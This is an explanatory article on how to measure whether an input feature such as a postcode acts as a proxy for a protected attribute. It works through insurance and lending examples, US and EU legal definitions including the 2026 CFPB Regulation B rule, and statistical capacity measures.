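# Measuring how strongly an input feature acts as a proxy for a protected attribute

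## What a proxy is and why correlation does not measure it

In the study of algorithmic discrimination, a proxy is a model input that stands in for a personal characteristic the model does not receive. The usual example is the postcode. A lender may leave race out of its credit model but keep the applicant's address. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, the address still contains much of the information about race. The same problem arises in insurance, hiring, parole and any other setting where an organisation uses a statistical model to help make decisions about people and the law forbids certain grounds for those decisions.

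A model takes facts about a person, called features and written X, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the amount an insurer expects to pay out. Analysts fit the model to past records, using regression or machine learning, so that its output is as close as possible to what happened. A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as race, sex or age that decisions may not be based on. Which characteristics are protected depends on the jurisdiction and industry. European law, for example, bars insurers from pricing by sex (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, *What is fair?*, 2024).

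The obvious way to comply is to delete A from the data and fit the model on the rest, which produces an attribute-blind model. This policy is called "blindness" or "fairness through unawareness". *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) reports that few researchers favour it, because machine learning can in effect recreate the missing attribute from the others. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example in which a lender's training data contain nothing about skin colour, but people from postal code F-67075 have often defaulted, so the model gives lower scores to applicants from there. If most of them share a skin colour, the model disadvantages that group, although nobody intended this.

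A dataset can reveal group membership through columns other than the protected attribute itself, which is called redundant encoding. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, mention names on a CV, where one column is enough to reveal a person's gender, and browsing histories, where it takes a combination of columns. Deleting these columns too can remove information the decision needs. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst note that criteria relevant to a sound decision often also reliably indicate group membership. A lender that removes everything correlated with race may have little left with which to tell good risks from bad. Almost any feature could serve as a proxy to some degree, so it is useful to measure how strongly a particular one does.

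American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including by intentionally using a stand-in for it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule affects groups unequally without justification, whatever the intention. The legal status of disparate impact in lending is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, abandoned it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Two civil-rights and community organisations sued in October to reverse the bureau's changes, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

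### Five quantities

People use the word "proxy" in two senses, which Tschantz illustrates with the sentences "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first says that zip codes correlate with race, which anyone can check with a map and census data, without looking at a model. The second says that a particular model uses zip code in place of race, and checking it requires examining that model and why zip code has the weight it does there. To do this, we need to distinguish five quantities.

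*Capacity* is how well a feature, or a set of features, predicts the protected attribute. It is a property of the population and does not depend on any model. *Influence* is how much the model's output changes when the feature changes and the other inputs stay fixed. An analyst can measure it without knowing anyone's protected attribute.

The effect of a feature on the output can have two parts. The *direct effect* is the part that would remain if the feature carried no information about the protected attribute. For example, some streets flood more than others regardless of who lives there, and insurance prices set by street will reflect this. The *proxy effect* is the part that exists only because the feature does carry that information. The *group gap* is the difference in average output between protected groups, whatever its cause.

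Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It is one way to measure a feature's capacity to stand in for a protected attribute, but it contains no information about the model. Even so, it is often the only test used. Ceccon and colleagues follow common usage when they define proxies simply as features that correlate with protected attributes. Lenders take a similar approach. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites research by Black and colleagues which found that reviewers look for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis" and often keep green, yellow and red lists of them.

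### A linear score

A small example shows what such a list can miss. The simplest kind of model is a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each feature's contribution to the group gap equals its weight times the difference between the groups' averages on that feature.

In an invented example, a credit score uses two features, each expressed in standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread). The groups differ by 1.0 in average length of credit history, which has a weight of 0.1 in the score, and by 0.3 in average number of recent loan applications, which has a weight of 2. Credit history therefore adds 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the gap between the groups' average scores, and loan applications add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the groups are equally large, the correlations with group membership are 0.5 for credit history and 0.15 for loan applications. A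 reviewer who ranked the features by correlation would flag credit history and pass loan applications, which add six times as much to the gap.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example of the same point in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. Their imaginary insurer holds two independent features, one with a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute and the other with a correlation of 0.1. The expected claim equals the weakly correlated feature, while the strongly correlated one affects only how widely claims scatter around that expectation. An insurer that charges the expected claim therefore gives the strongly correlated feature no weight. Adding the protected attribute to the model would not change any price, so Lindholm and colleagues regard the price as free of proxy discrimination, even though it still has a correlation of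 0.1 with the attribute.

A test that counts a feature as a proxy whenever it both correlates with the attribute and influences the output includes too many features. Tschantz considers a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The test result correlates with race, and the model relies on it heavily. Calling the test a proxy for race would still be odd, since the allele has far more to do with the disease than race has to do with either. If the allele were equally common in all races, the test would predict the disease just as well. In the terms above, the test affects the prediction directly, however strongly it correlates with race.

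### Two postcodes

Separating a direct effect from a proxy effect requires knowing why the feature predicts the outcome. The smallest example that shows this has one feature and one protected attribute, each with two values.

An insurer covers two groups of equal size, A = 0 and A = 1, who live in two postcodes, X = 0 and X = 1. Of group 1, 80% live in postcode 1; of group 0, 20% do. Each postcode then holds half of the customers. Postcode 1 is 80% group 1, postcode 0 is 20% group 1, and the correlation between postcode and group is 0.6. All of this stays fixed. What varies is the source of the losses, for which there are three cases:

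- Case I: the expected loss is 100 + 50X. Only the place matters.
- Case II: the expected loss is 100 + 50A. Only the group matters.
- Case III: the expected loss is 100 + 30X + 20A. Both matter.

The insurer fits an attribute-blind model, which here charges each customer the average loss in their postcode. In case I the prices are 100 in postcode 0 and 150 in postcode 1. In case II the postcode does not affect anyone's loss, but the mix of residents differs. The average in postcode 1 is 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140, and in postcode 0 it is 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 100 = 110. Residents of postcode 1 therefore pay 30 more only because more of their neighbours belong to group 1. Members of group 0 who live there also pay the extra 30, although their expected loss is 100. In case III the same arithmetic gives 104 and 146.

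The general rule behind these sums is

price(x) = Σₐ loss(x, a) × P(A = a | X = x),

or in words: take the expected loss of each group at that postcode, and weight it by the group's share of the people there. Lindholm and colleagues build their 2024 account of proxy discrimination on this identity. The insurer never looks at anyone's group, and still the probability of belonging to each group, given the postcode, sits inside the price.

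The identity also shows how to split the price difference between postcodes into a direct effect and a proxy effect. If we replace each postcode's mix of groups with the overall mix, which is half and half, the postcode no longer carries any information about the group. The same substitution yields the corrected price that Lindholm and colleagues propose. The price difference that remains is the direct effect. It is 50 in case I, 0 in case II, where both prices become 125, and 30 in case III, where they become 110 and 140. The proxy effect is the part of the original difference that the substitution removes.

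| | Case I | Case II | Case III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100 + 50X | 100 + 50A | 100 + 30X + 20A |
| Correlation of postcode and group | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attribute-blind price, postcode 0 | 100 | 110 | 104 |
| Attribute-blind price, postcode 1 | 150 | 140 | 146 |
| Influence of postcode on price | 50 | 30 | 42 |
| Direct effect | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Proxy effect | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| Group gap | 30 | 18 | 25.2 |

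The correlation is the same in all three cases, but the proxy effect is zero in case I, the whole price difference in case II and somewhat over a quarter of it in case III. The proxy effect varies because it is the product of two numbers. The first is the difference between the postcodes in their share of group 1, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The second is the difference in expected loss between the groups within a postcode, which is 0, 50 and 20 in the three cases. Statisticians call this product the omitted-variable formula. Correlation reflects only the first number. Lindholm and colleagues give two necessary conditions for a proxy effect: the features must allow some inference about the attribute, and the attribute must make a difference to the expected loss among people with the same features.

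They also give an example that satisfies only the condition about inference. Women in an insurer's portfolio are 35 on average and men 45, so age reveals a good deal about sex, but the expected claim depends on age alone. Men pay more on average, but no part of the price relies on inferring sex from age. This is the same as case I, with age in place of postcode.

*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to case III. The feature X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a customer belongs to group 1 with probability X. The expected loss is ½ + X + A. Averaging over the groups at each value of X gives an attribute-blind price of ½ + 2X. Half of the slope on X is its own effect on the loss, and the other half comes from X acting as a proxy for A.

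### Why the group gap does not measure it either

The gap between what the two groups pay on average depends on the model, unlike correlation, but it does not measure proxying either. In the two-postcode example, 80% of group 1 and only 20% of group 0 pay the price of postcode 1, so the gap is always 0.6 times the influence of the postcode. It is 30 in case I, 18 in case II and 25.2 in case III. The gap is therefore widest in case I, which involves no proxying, and narrowest in case II, where the postcode acts only as a proxy. Ranking the three insurers by this gap would exactly reverse their order by reliance on a proxy.

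In Case II, group 1 costs 50 more per head, so an insurer that openly priced by group would produce a gap of 50. The attribute-blind insurer produces a smaller gap of 18, but all of it comes from the proxy. Proxying can even make a gap disappear. Suppose the expected loss is 100 + 30X − 50A, so that postcode 1 is riskier but members of group 1 are safer customers. The attribute-blind price is 90 in both postcodes, and the group gap is zero, because the postcode's direct effect of 30 and its proxy effect of −30 cancel out. Group 1 no longer benefits from its lower losses. Lindholm and colleagues warn that proxy discrimination sometimes masks demographic disparities.

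Two cases can have the same prices and the same correlation but different proxy effects. Suppose the loss were 110 + 30X, with no role for the group. The prices would be 110 and 140, the correlation 0.6 and the group gap 18, all as in case II, but the proxy effect would be zero instead of 30. An auditor who has only the postcodes, groups and prices cannot tell these cases apart by any calculation. The auditor also needs the losses, broken down by group within each postcode. Lindholm and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding argument that measures of group fairness describe the joint behaviour of inputs and prices, whereas proxy discrimination lies in how the price came about. They therefore define a separate measure for each.

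The same issue arises with real postcodes. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) analysed quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois. After they controlled for risk and geography, minority zip codes paid between $34 and $158 a year more than white zip codes, depending on the insurer, and all 34 insurers failed the test of equal prices at equal risk. This gap is a stricter measure than the plain group gap because it compares only areas of similar risk, but it still doesn't show which insurers use proxies. Huang and Hooker therefore also tested whether a rating variable's weight shifts when the protected attribute is added to the regression, and only 16 of the 34 insurers showed a shift large enough to count. The data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers, and the paper presents the results as an illustration of the method, not as a verdict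 on any company.

### The order of work

Before measuring how strongly a feature acts as a proxy, an analyst has to choose which question to answer. A regulator looking for deliberate proxies, an insurer checking its own prices and a researcher comparing groups may each want a different one of the five quantities, and these can lead to opposite conclusions.

The analyst next checks capacity, because a feature that carries no information about the protected attribute, alone or combined with the others, cannot act as a proxy for it. This is the step where correlation is useful, as a first screen. The analyst then measures influence. A feature that barely changes the output seldom needs further work, but the cancelling example above is a reason to check before dropping it.

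It makes sense to isolate the proxy effect only after that, because this is the hardest step and the one that requires outcomes for each group. The analyst must judge separately whether the data allow it. If everyone in postcode 1 belonged to group 1 and everyone in postcode 0 to group 0, all three cases would show losses of 100 and 150, and an insurer could not work out from any amount of data from those two postcodes whether its prices reflected the postcode or the group. Once the analyst knows what the evidence can support, the remaining step is to keep the feature, alter it or remove it.

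## Choosing the question: what researchers and the law count as a proxy

People who ask whether a feature is a proxy may be asking different questions. A reviewer may ask whether postcodes reveal race. A statistician may ask whether postcodes would still predict default among people of the same race. A court may ask whether a lender chose postcodes in order to turn a group away.

### The elements of a definition

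Tschantz compared the definitions that researchers and lawyers have proposed and found that they combine a few relationships between the feature, the protected attribute and the model's output. The most basic is capacity, and Tschantz would not call a feature a "proxy" without at least some of it. The next is proxy use, which means that the feature's value helps cause the output, and an analyst with access to the model can measure it as influence. A third is "bottom line impact", an association between the output and the attribute, which corresponds to the group gap.

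All three can hold with little connection between them. Suppose a lender's model gives a small weight to postcode and a large one to income, and two groups differ widely in income. Postcode reveals the group, the model uses postcode, and the groups receive different scores, yet deleting postcode would barely narrow the gap. Tschantz therefore adds "second-order" elements, in which one relationship causes another. The use of a feature is consequential if it causes the gap, and capacity-induced if the model uses the feature because the feature reveals the attribute. The proxy effect measures the extent to which the use is capacity-induced.

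To test for capacity-induced use, Tschantz suggests training the same algorithm on data sets in which the feature reveals the attribute and on others in which it does not. If the algorithm relies on the feature only when the feature reveals the attribute, the capacity causes the use. The corrected prices in the two-postcode example apply the same idea by giving both postcodes the same mix of groups. Tschantz warns that there is no obvious standard way to remove a feature's capacity from a data set, and that the result can depend on the method.

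A related element is substitution, where the model uses the feature because the attribute is not available as an input. Substitution often accompanies capacity-induced use, but some algorithms, such as ridge regression, spread weight over every feature that correlates with the outcome. Such an algorithm may keep using postcode even after it receives the group as an input, although postcode was useful because of its link with the group.

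Tschantz does not choose among the definitions. Each element comes in degrees, and the word fits better when more elements hold and when they hold more strongly. Tschantz also doubts the value of research that tries to define proxy discrimination precisely and eliminate it, because a definition narrow enough to enforce would deserve another name and a broad one would rule out almost all classification. This is a good argument against a single yes-or-no label but a weaker one against measuring the elements separately, and Tschantz does recommend that auditors rank features by size of use.

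### Three definitions and three postcodes

Anupam Datta and colleagues count a feature as a proxy in use when it has both capacity and influence. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues combine the two in causal terms. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz also ask why the feature is useful. In their example, a life insurer cannot legally use genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims because members tend to carry the gene.

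Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give an example that falls outside this definition. Suppose education enriches people's vocabulary and tends to weaken religious belief. A hiring algorithm that rewards vocabulary will then disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary indicates education among believers and non-believers alike, so its usefulness does not come from revealing religion.

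The Federal Reserve's study of credit scoring used a similar idea as a statistical test: a characteristic is a proxy if its predictive power disappears once the analyst controls for the protected attribute. The test does not specify how much of that power must disappear. Prince and Schwarcz expect that membership of the Facebook group would stop predicting claims altogether in a model that included the gene. But in another passage that Tschantz quotes, they require only that the feature's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its unequal effect on the group.

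The difference matters for the three insurers, whose losses depend on the place (case I), the group (case II) or both (case III). Within a single group, expected losses in the postcodes differ by 50 in case I, 0 in case II and 30 in case III. Without controlling for the group, they differ by 50, 30 and 42.

| Is postcode a proxy if the definition requires... | Case I | Case II | Case III |
|---|---|---|---|
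| Capacity only? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity and influence? | Yes (influence 50) | Yes (30) | Yes (42) |
| Capacity, influence and a group gap? | Yes (gap 30) | Yes (18) | Yes (25.2) |
| Predictive power that disappears entirely? | No | Yes | No |
| Predictive power that disappears at least in part? | No | Yes | Yes (12 of 42) |

The third row matches the policy of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which, according to Tschantz, brings disparate-impact cases only where the overall result also shows a disparity. The first three definitions do not distinguish between the cases. Most real features resemble case III, and whether they count as proxies depends on whether the definition requires all of the predictive power to disappear. Reporting the proportion, 12 of 42, avoids having to choose between a definition that requires this and one that doesn't.

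Only the capacity definition counts postcode as a proxy when the insurer's two effects cancel out, and it would count any other feature that reveals the group. The other four definitions require postcode to influence the price or predict the loss, and it does neither here. An analyst who cares about the discount that group 1 loses has to look for the proxy effect directly.

### The dispute over what makes a trait a proxy

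Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether any of these relationships is the right one. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) sorts the existing accounts into statistical, historical and intentional ones, and tests them on two cases. One is the Facebook group. In the other, a bank's algorithm with no data on race uses zip codes to predict repayment and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers.

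Prince and Schwarcz's account fits the Facebook group. Hellman argues that it fails for the bank, because zip codes also track wealth and income and would still predict repayment after the analyst controlled for race. This objection relies on the stricter reading of their definition. On the "at least in part" reading, zip code would count as a proxy to the extent that controlling for race reduced its predictive power.

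The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives a historical account of proxies. Johnson distinguishes the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model from the "hard proxy problem" of determining when the relationship between a feature and a protected group is meaningful. In Hellman's summary, Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy when discrimination against the group began a chain of causes that explains why the feature picks out the people it does. Johnson calls the focus on correlation "a red herring" and does not require any present correlation.

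Zip codes easily count as proxies under Johnson's account. In the postcode example, if past discrimination put group 1 in postcode 1, postcode would plausibly be a proxy in all three cases, whatever causes the losses. The Facebook group is harder to count as a proxy, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

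Intentional accounts define a proxy by the decision-maker's purpose. Hellman finds this view in a US constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil-service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that this would be sex discrimination only if the legislature had acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, neither of Hellman's cases involves a proxy, and machine-learning models would hardly ever use one, since nobody programs the algorithm to look for a group.

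Johnson believes that one account can correctly describe what proxies are, and tests candidate accounts against cases. If using a feature feels morally dubious, Johnson takes that feeling as fallible evidence that the feature has a real explanatory connection to the protected group. Hellman replies that all three accounts match ways people use the word "proxy", and that description alone gives no reason to prefer one. She thinks people who consider such cases are judging whether the law or morality should treat the feature as if it were the protected attribute, so the feelings Johnson relies on may reflect that judgement instead.

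Johnson could answer that a moral reaction can be a clue to a causal fact without that fact being moral. But the Facebook case seems dubious to many people even though it lacks the history that the historical account requires. Either the reaction is a misleading clue in that case, or the historical account is incomplete.

Hellman's alternative depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. If discrimination requires the decision-maker to take the attribute as a reason, only intentional proxies count, but if the attribute need only cause the treatment, all three accounts remain possible. Hellman takes the causal view and holds that the law protects traits such as race and sex because unequal treatment based on them tends to demean people, so a proxy must express something similarly demeaning. On this view, a model that marks down graduates of Wellesley,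 a women's college, uses a proxy for sex. Zip code is plausibly a proxy for race, though the case is less clear. A university does not use a proxy for race when it favours applicants whose parents did not attend college, even if its purpose is to admit more Black and Latino students.

Hellman does not defend these premises in the paper, and someone who disagrees with them will sort the cases differently. An analyst can measure a feature's capacity and its proxy effect, but cannot tell from either number what rejecting someone because of that feature would express.

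### American law after the 2026 credit rule

US lending regulation has moved towards the intentional definition. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. A passage in the official commentary had allowed that a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a group might be unlawful, unless the lender showed a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The bureau deleted that passage and a warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged on the same ground.

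The bureau bases its argument on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and contains no similar phrase. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that left agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and to a Ninth Circuit decision that allowed such claims. The bureau found the legislative history insufficient and noted that the Supreme Court has never decided whether this statute allows disparate-impact claims.

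Under an exception in the new commentary, neutral criteria remain unlawful to the extent that they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of protected characteristics. The wording closely follows a July 2025 memorandum by Attorney General Pam Bondi, which Hellman quotes in discussing university admissions. Because the exception includes "advantaging", it could also apply to a lender that picks a feature to approve more applicants from a disadvantaged group.

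The bureau now uses a distinction that Prince and Schwarcz had already drawn. According to Tschantz, they treat a proxy that someone deliberately builds into a model as disparate treatment, and one that an algorithm finds because it improves accuracy as a form of disparate impact. The bureau keeps liability for disparate treatment but ends it for disparate impact. If the three insurers were lenders, the one in case II would not be liable under the bureau's reading for using a postcode that its algorithm had simply found useful, although the whole price difference is a proxy effect. The one in case I could be liable if its managers had chosen postcode to keep group 1 out, even though the proxy effect is zero.

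The law is less clear when a lender measures a large proxy effect and keeps the feature anyway. If courts apply the distinction from *Feeney*, knowing about the effect would not be enough to prove intentional discrimination, because the lender might have kept the feature in spite of the effect. The bureau declined to say what statistical evidence would support such a claim and left this to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may go on using "proxy analysis" to check their compliance. The term has a different meaning there and refers to estimating the make-up of the applicant pool when the lender has not recorded people's protected attributes.

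Many of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and some commenters argued that disparate impact matters most for AI-driven credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The bureau answered that neutral policies can still be unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts, and that disparate-impact liability could discourage the use of AI to widen access to credit. Its answer does not cover cases where a model uses a proxy that nobody intended it to use.

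The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the rule in the federal district court for Massachusetts, as Rouzer reports. Theirs is the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule destroys the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

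Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws, including the Fair Housing Act for home loans and some states' own rules. But federal enforcement is shrinking. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing such claims in August. State rules are also being challenged. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the lenders' association has asked a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

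Even where disparate-impact law applies, it may not prevent companies from using accurate proxies. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a company whose algorithm uses such a proxy can usually show business necessity easily, because the feature does predict the outcome. Tschantz recounts that Daniel Westreich and James Grimmelmann would instead require an employer to show that its model's scores explain job performance, not merely correlate with it. A measurement of the proxy effect would be useful evidence under their standard.

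### The European test

European Union law does not require intent for direct discrimination, its nearest counterpart to disparate treatment. Decision-makers generally cannot justify direct discrimination once a claimant has proved it. Indirect discrimination, like disparate impact, can be lawful if the decision-maker has a proportionate justification. Whether a decision-maker can justify using a feature therefore depends largely on whether that use counts as direct discrimination.

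Weerts and colleagues draw a two-step test from the case law. The first step, proxy capacity, requires an "inextricable link" between the feature and the protected attribute. The second, proxy use, requires that the feature significantly influenced the person's less favourable treatment, though it need not have been the main cause. They offer the test for finding the clearest cases, and warn that a model it does not flag may still discriminate.

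Courts require a much stronger link than a correlation. British courts ask for "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy met this test because it disadvantaged only men, even though most men were unaffected. The EU's Court of Justice is somewhat more flexible. It has held that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs may be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts look for a deterministic relationship, and often ask whether the person would have met the criterion "but for" the protected attribute.

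They illustrate the first step with the Adult data set, which holds census records of 48,842 Americans from 1994. Mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when they are interchangeable, is only 0.271 between sex and a person's relationship to the householder. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are male, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are female. The overall score is low because categories such as "own child" contain both sexes. An analyst checking for an inextricable link therefore has to look at individual categories as well as the overall score.

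A perfect match in the data is not enough to make a feature a proxy either. All 23 people in the data set whose native country is Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the sample is tiny, and it is hard to say that someone would have come from another country if their race were different. The Court of Justice has also refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth. However, several features together may be inextricably linked to a protected attribute even if none of them is on its own. If a school used to admit only boys, a requirement to have attended it and to be above a certain age may select only men.

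For the second step, an analyst can change the feature and see whether the person's score or decision changes. Even if it does, the courts distinguish a reason for the treatment from its background. A British tribunal rejected the claim of a woman whose manager dismissed her after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would not have been dismissed but for her sex. The tribunal found that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship.

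The postcode example would probably fail at the first step, since one in five residents of postcode 1 belongs to group 0 and pays the same higher price. The three insurers would then face at most a claim of indirect discrimination, and each could try to justify its prices. The proxy effect could matter at that point, because an insurer whose prices reflect flooding has a more obvious justification than one whose prices reflect only who lives there.

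| Question | Who asks it | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature reveal the protected attribute? | Reviewers screening a model's inputs | Capacity, for the feature alone and in combination with others |
| Does the model rely on a feature that reveals it? | Datta and colleagues | Capacity and influence |
| Does using the feature widen the difference between groups? | Claimants alleging disparate impact | The group gap with and without the feature |
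| Does the feature predict the outcome because it stands in for the attribute? | Prince and Schwarcz; the Federal Reserve | Re-estimation and the proxy effect, which need outcomes for each group |
| Did past discrimination create the connection? | Johnson | Historical and causal evidence |
| Did someone choose the feature in order to help or harm a group? | The CFPB | Records and testimony about the choice, with statistics as supporting evidence |
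| Would the person have met the criterion but for the attribute, and did it affect their treatment? | Weerts and colleagues | A near-perfect match in some category, a causal explanation for it, and influence on that person's result |

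## Measuring how much a feature reveals about the protected attribute

Capacity is how much easier it becomes to guess someone's group after learning the feature X. An analyst can measure it using only X and the protected attribute A for the same people, without a model or outcomes. In the two-postcode example, knowing a customer's postcode raises the chance of guessing their group correctly from 50% to 80%. Most features have more than two values, and the common measures differ in how they combine what each value reveals into a single number.

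### Averages over the whole population

Pearson correlation compares the groups' averages. If A takes the values 0 and 1,

r = (mean of X in group 1 − mean of X in group 0) × √(π(1 − π)) / sd(X),

where π is group 1's share of the population, or base rate, and sd(X) is the standard deviation of X. Two groups with the same average have a correlation of zero, whatever else distinguishes them. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a middling income, while group 0 consists of rich and poor people in equal numbers. Income would then reveal the group almost perfectly, but the correlation could still be zero. Correlation also requires numbers, so for a feature such as occupation the analyst has to make a separate yes-or-no column for each category.

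Cramér's V handles categories directly. It rescales the chi-squared statistic, which compares the counts in a table of X by A with the counts one would expect if the two were unrelated. When A has two values, the formula reduces to

V² = Σₓ P(x) × (P(A = 1 | x) − π)² / (π(1 − π)).

V is based on the squared distance between the group's share at each value of X and its base rate, weighted by the proportion of people who have that value. For the two postcodes, V is 0.6, the same as the correlation. Because of the weighting, V can be low even when a rare value reveals a lot about group membership. If the base rate is 20%, and 1% of people have a value at which the group's share is 82.6%, V is only 0.16.

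Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from learning X:

I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) × ln[P(x, a) / (P(x)P(a))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero only if X and A are independent, so it responds to relationships of any shape. Although Weerts and colleagues give its maximum as 1, with this formula the maximum is the uncertainty in A itself, which is 0.69 for two equal groups and less for unequal ones. For sex in the Adult census data it is 0.64, so their score of 0.271 for a person's relationship to the householder is about 43% of the maximum and stronger than it looks. Rare values count for little, as they do in Cramér's V.

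Distance correlation compares pairs of people. It is high if people who are far apart on X also tend to belong to different groups. The analyst computes the distance between every two people i and j on X and on A, and subtracts row and column averages (adding back the overall average) to get aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ. Then

dCor = √( mean(aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ) / √(mean(aᵢⱼ²) × mean(bᵢⱼ²)) ).

The population value of this measure is zero only when the feature and the protected attribute are independent, so it can detect the income pattern that correlation misses. But because it averages over all pairs, a small cluster of group members hardly changes it.

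### Predicting the attribute with a classifier

Instead of choosing a formula for the association, an analyst can train a classifier to predict A from X and see how often it is right. Plain accuracy is misleading for small groups. If a group makes up 3% of the population, a classifier that always answers "not a member" is 97% accurate and has learned nothing. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, used the balanced error rate instead, which averages the error rates in the two groups:

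BER = ( P(guess 0 | A = 1) + P(guess 1 | A = 0) ) / 2.

The classifier that always predicts no has a balanced error rate of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Predicting the group from the two postcodes gives a rate of 0.2.

Feldman and colleagues wanted to check for disparate impact without access to the algorithm that makes the decisions. They used the "80% rule", under which a selection process is suspect if the minority's selection rate is less than 80% of the majority's. Any decision that breaks this rule can also be used to predict a person's group. Suppose an employer hires 40% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, which is exactly at the limit. Someone who guesses "majority" for everyone hired and "minority" for everyone rejected will be wrong about 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority. The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 0.45. In general,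 the balanced error rate at the limit is ½ − β/8, where β is the minority's selection rate. If no classifier can predict the group from the features with a balanced error rate of 0.45 or lower, then no decision based on those features that hires at least 40% of the minority can break the rule.

The guarantee is weak for selective decisions. At a selection rate of 2%, the limit is 0.4975, and an auditor could hardly prove that no classifier has a lower balanced error rate. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out that a decision can have a severe disparate impact even when its balanced error rate is close to ½. For example, an employer that hires 1% of the majority and nobody from the minority has a balanced error rate of 0.495. The guarantee also covers only the group gap, not the proxy effect.

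The AUC, a related score, is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen group member above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If a classifier predicts the protected attribute poorly by any of these measures, the reason may only be that it was too simple. Feldman and colleagues note that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive.

### The most revealing value

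A flexible model can single out one value of a feature and treat the few people who have it differently. Sharma therefore proposed a test in November 2026 that ignores the average. The analyst divides X into regions, finds the region R with the highest share of group members, and calls the feature a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

max over R of P(A = 1 | X in R) ≥ T.

Each category of a categorical feature is a region, while a region of a numeric feature might be a tenth of the records, sorted by X. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, including a way to adjust features that the test identifies.

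The threshold depends on the size of the group. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in region R belongs to the group are the odds in the whole population, π/(1 − π), multiplied by a Bayes factor B. This factor is how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. Sharma fixes B for all groups and derives the threshold from it:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19 and a base rate of 20%, T = 3.8/4.6 = 0.826.

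A single cut-off for every group, such as a 95% share of group members, would require the strongest evidence for the smallest minorities. Odds at 95% are 19 to 1. A group that makes up half the population starts from even odds, so a region needs a Bayes factor of 19 to reach the cut-off. A group that makes up 3% starts from odds of 0.03/0.97, so a region needs a factor of about 614. For a group that makes up 80%, the factor is only 4.75. If the Bayes factor B is fixed at 19 instead, the threshold for the 3% group falls to 37%.

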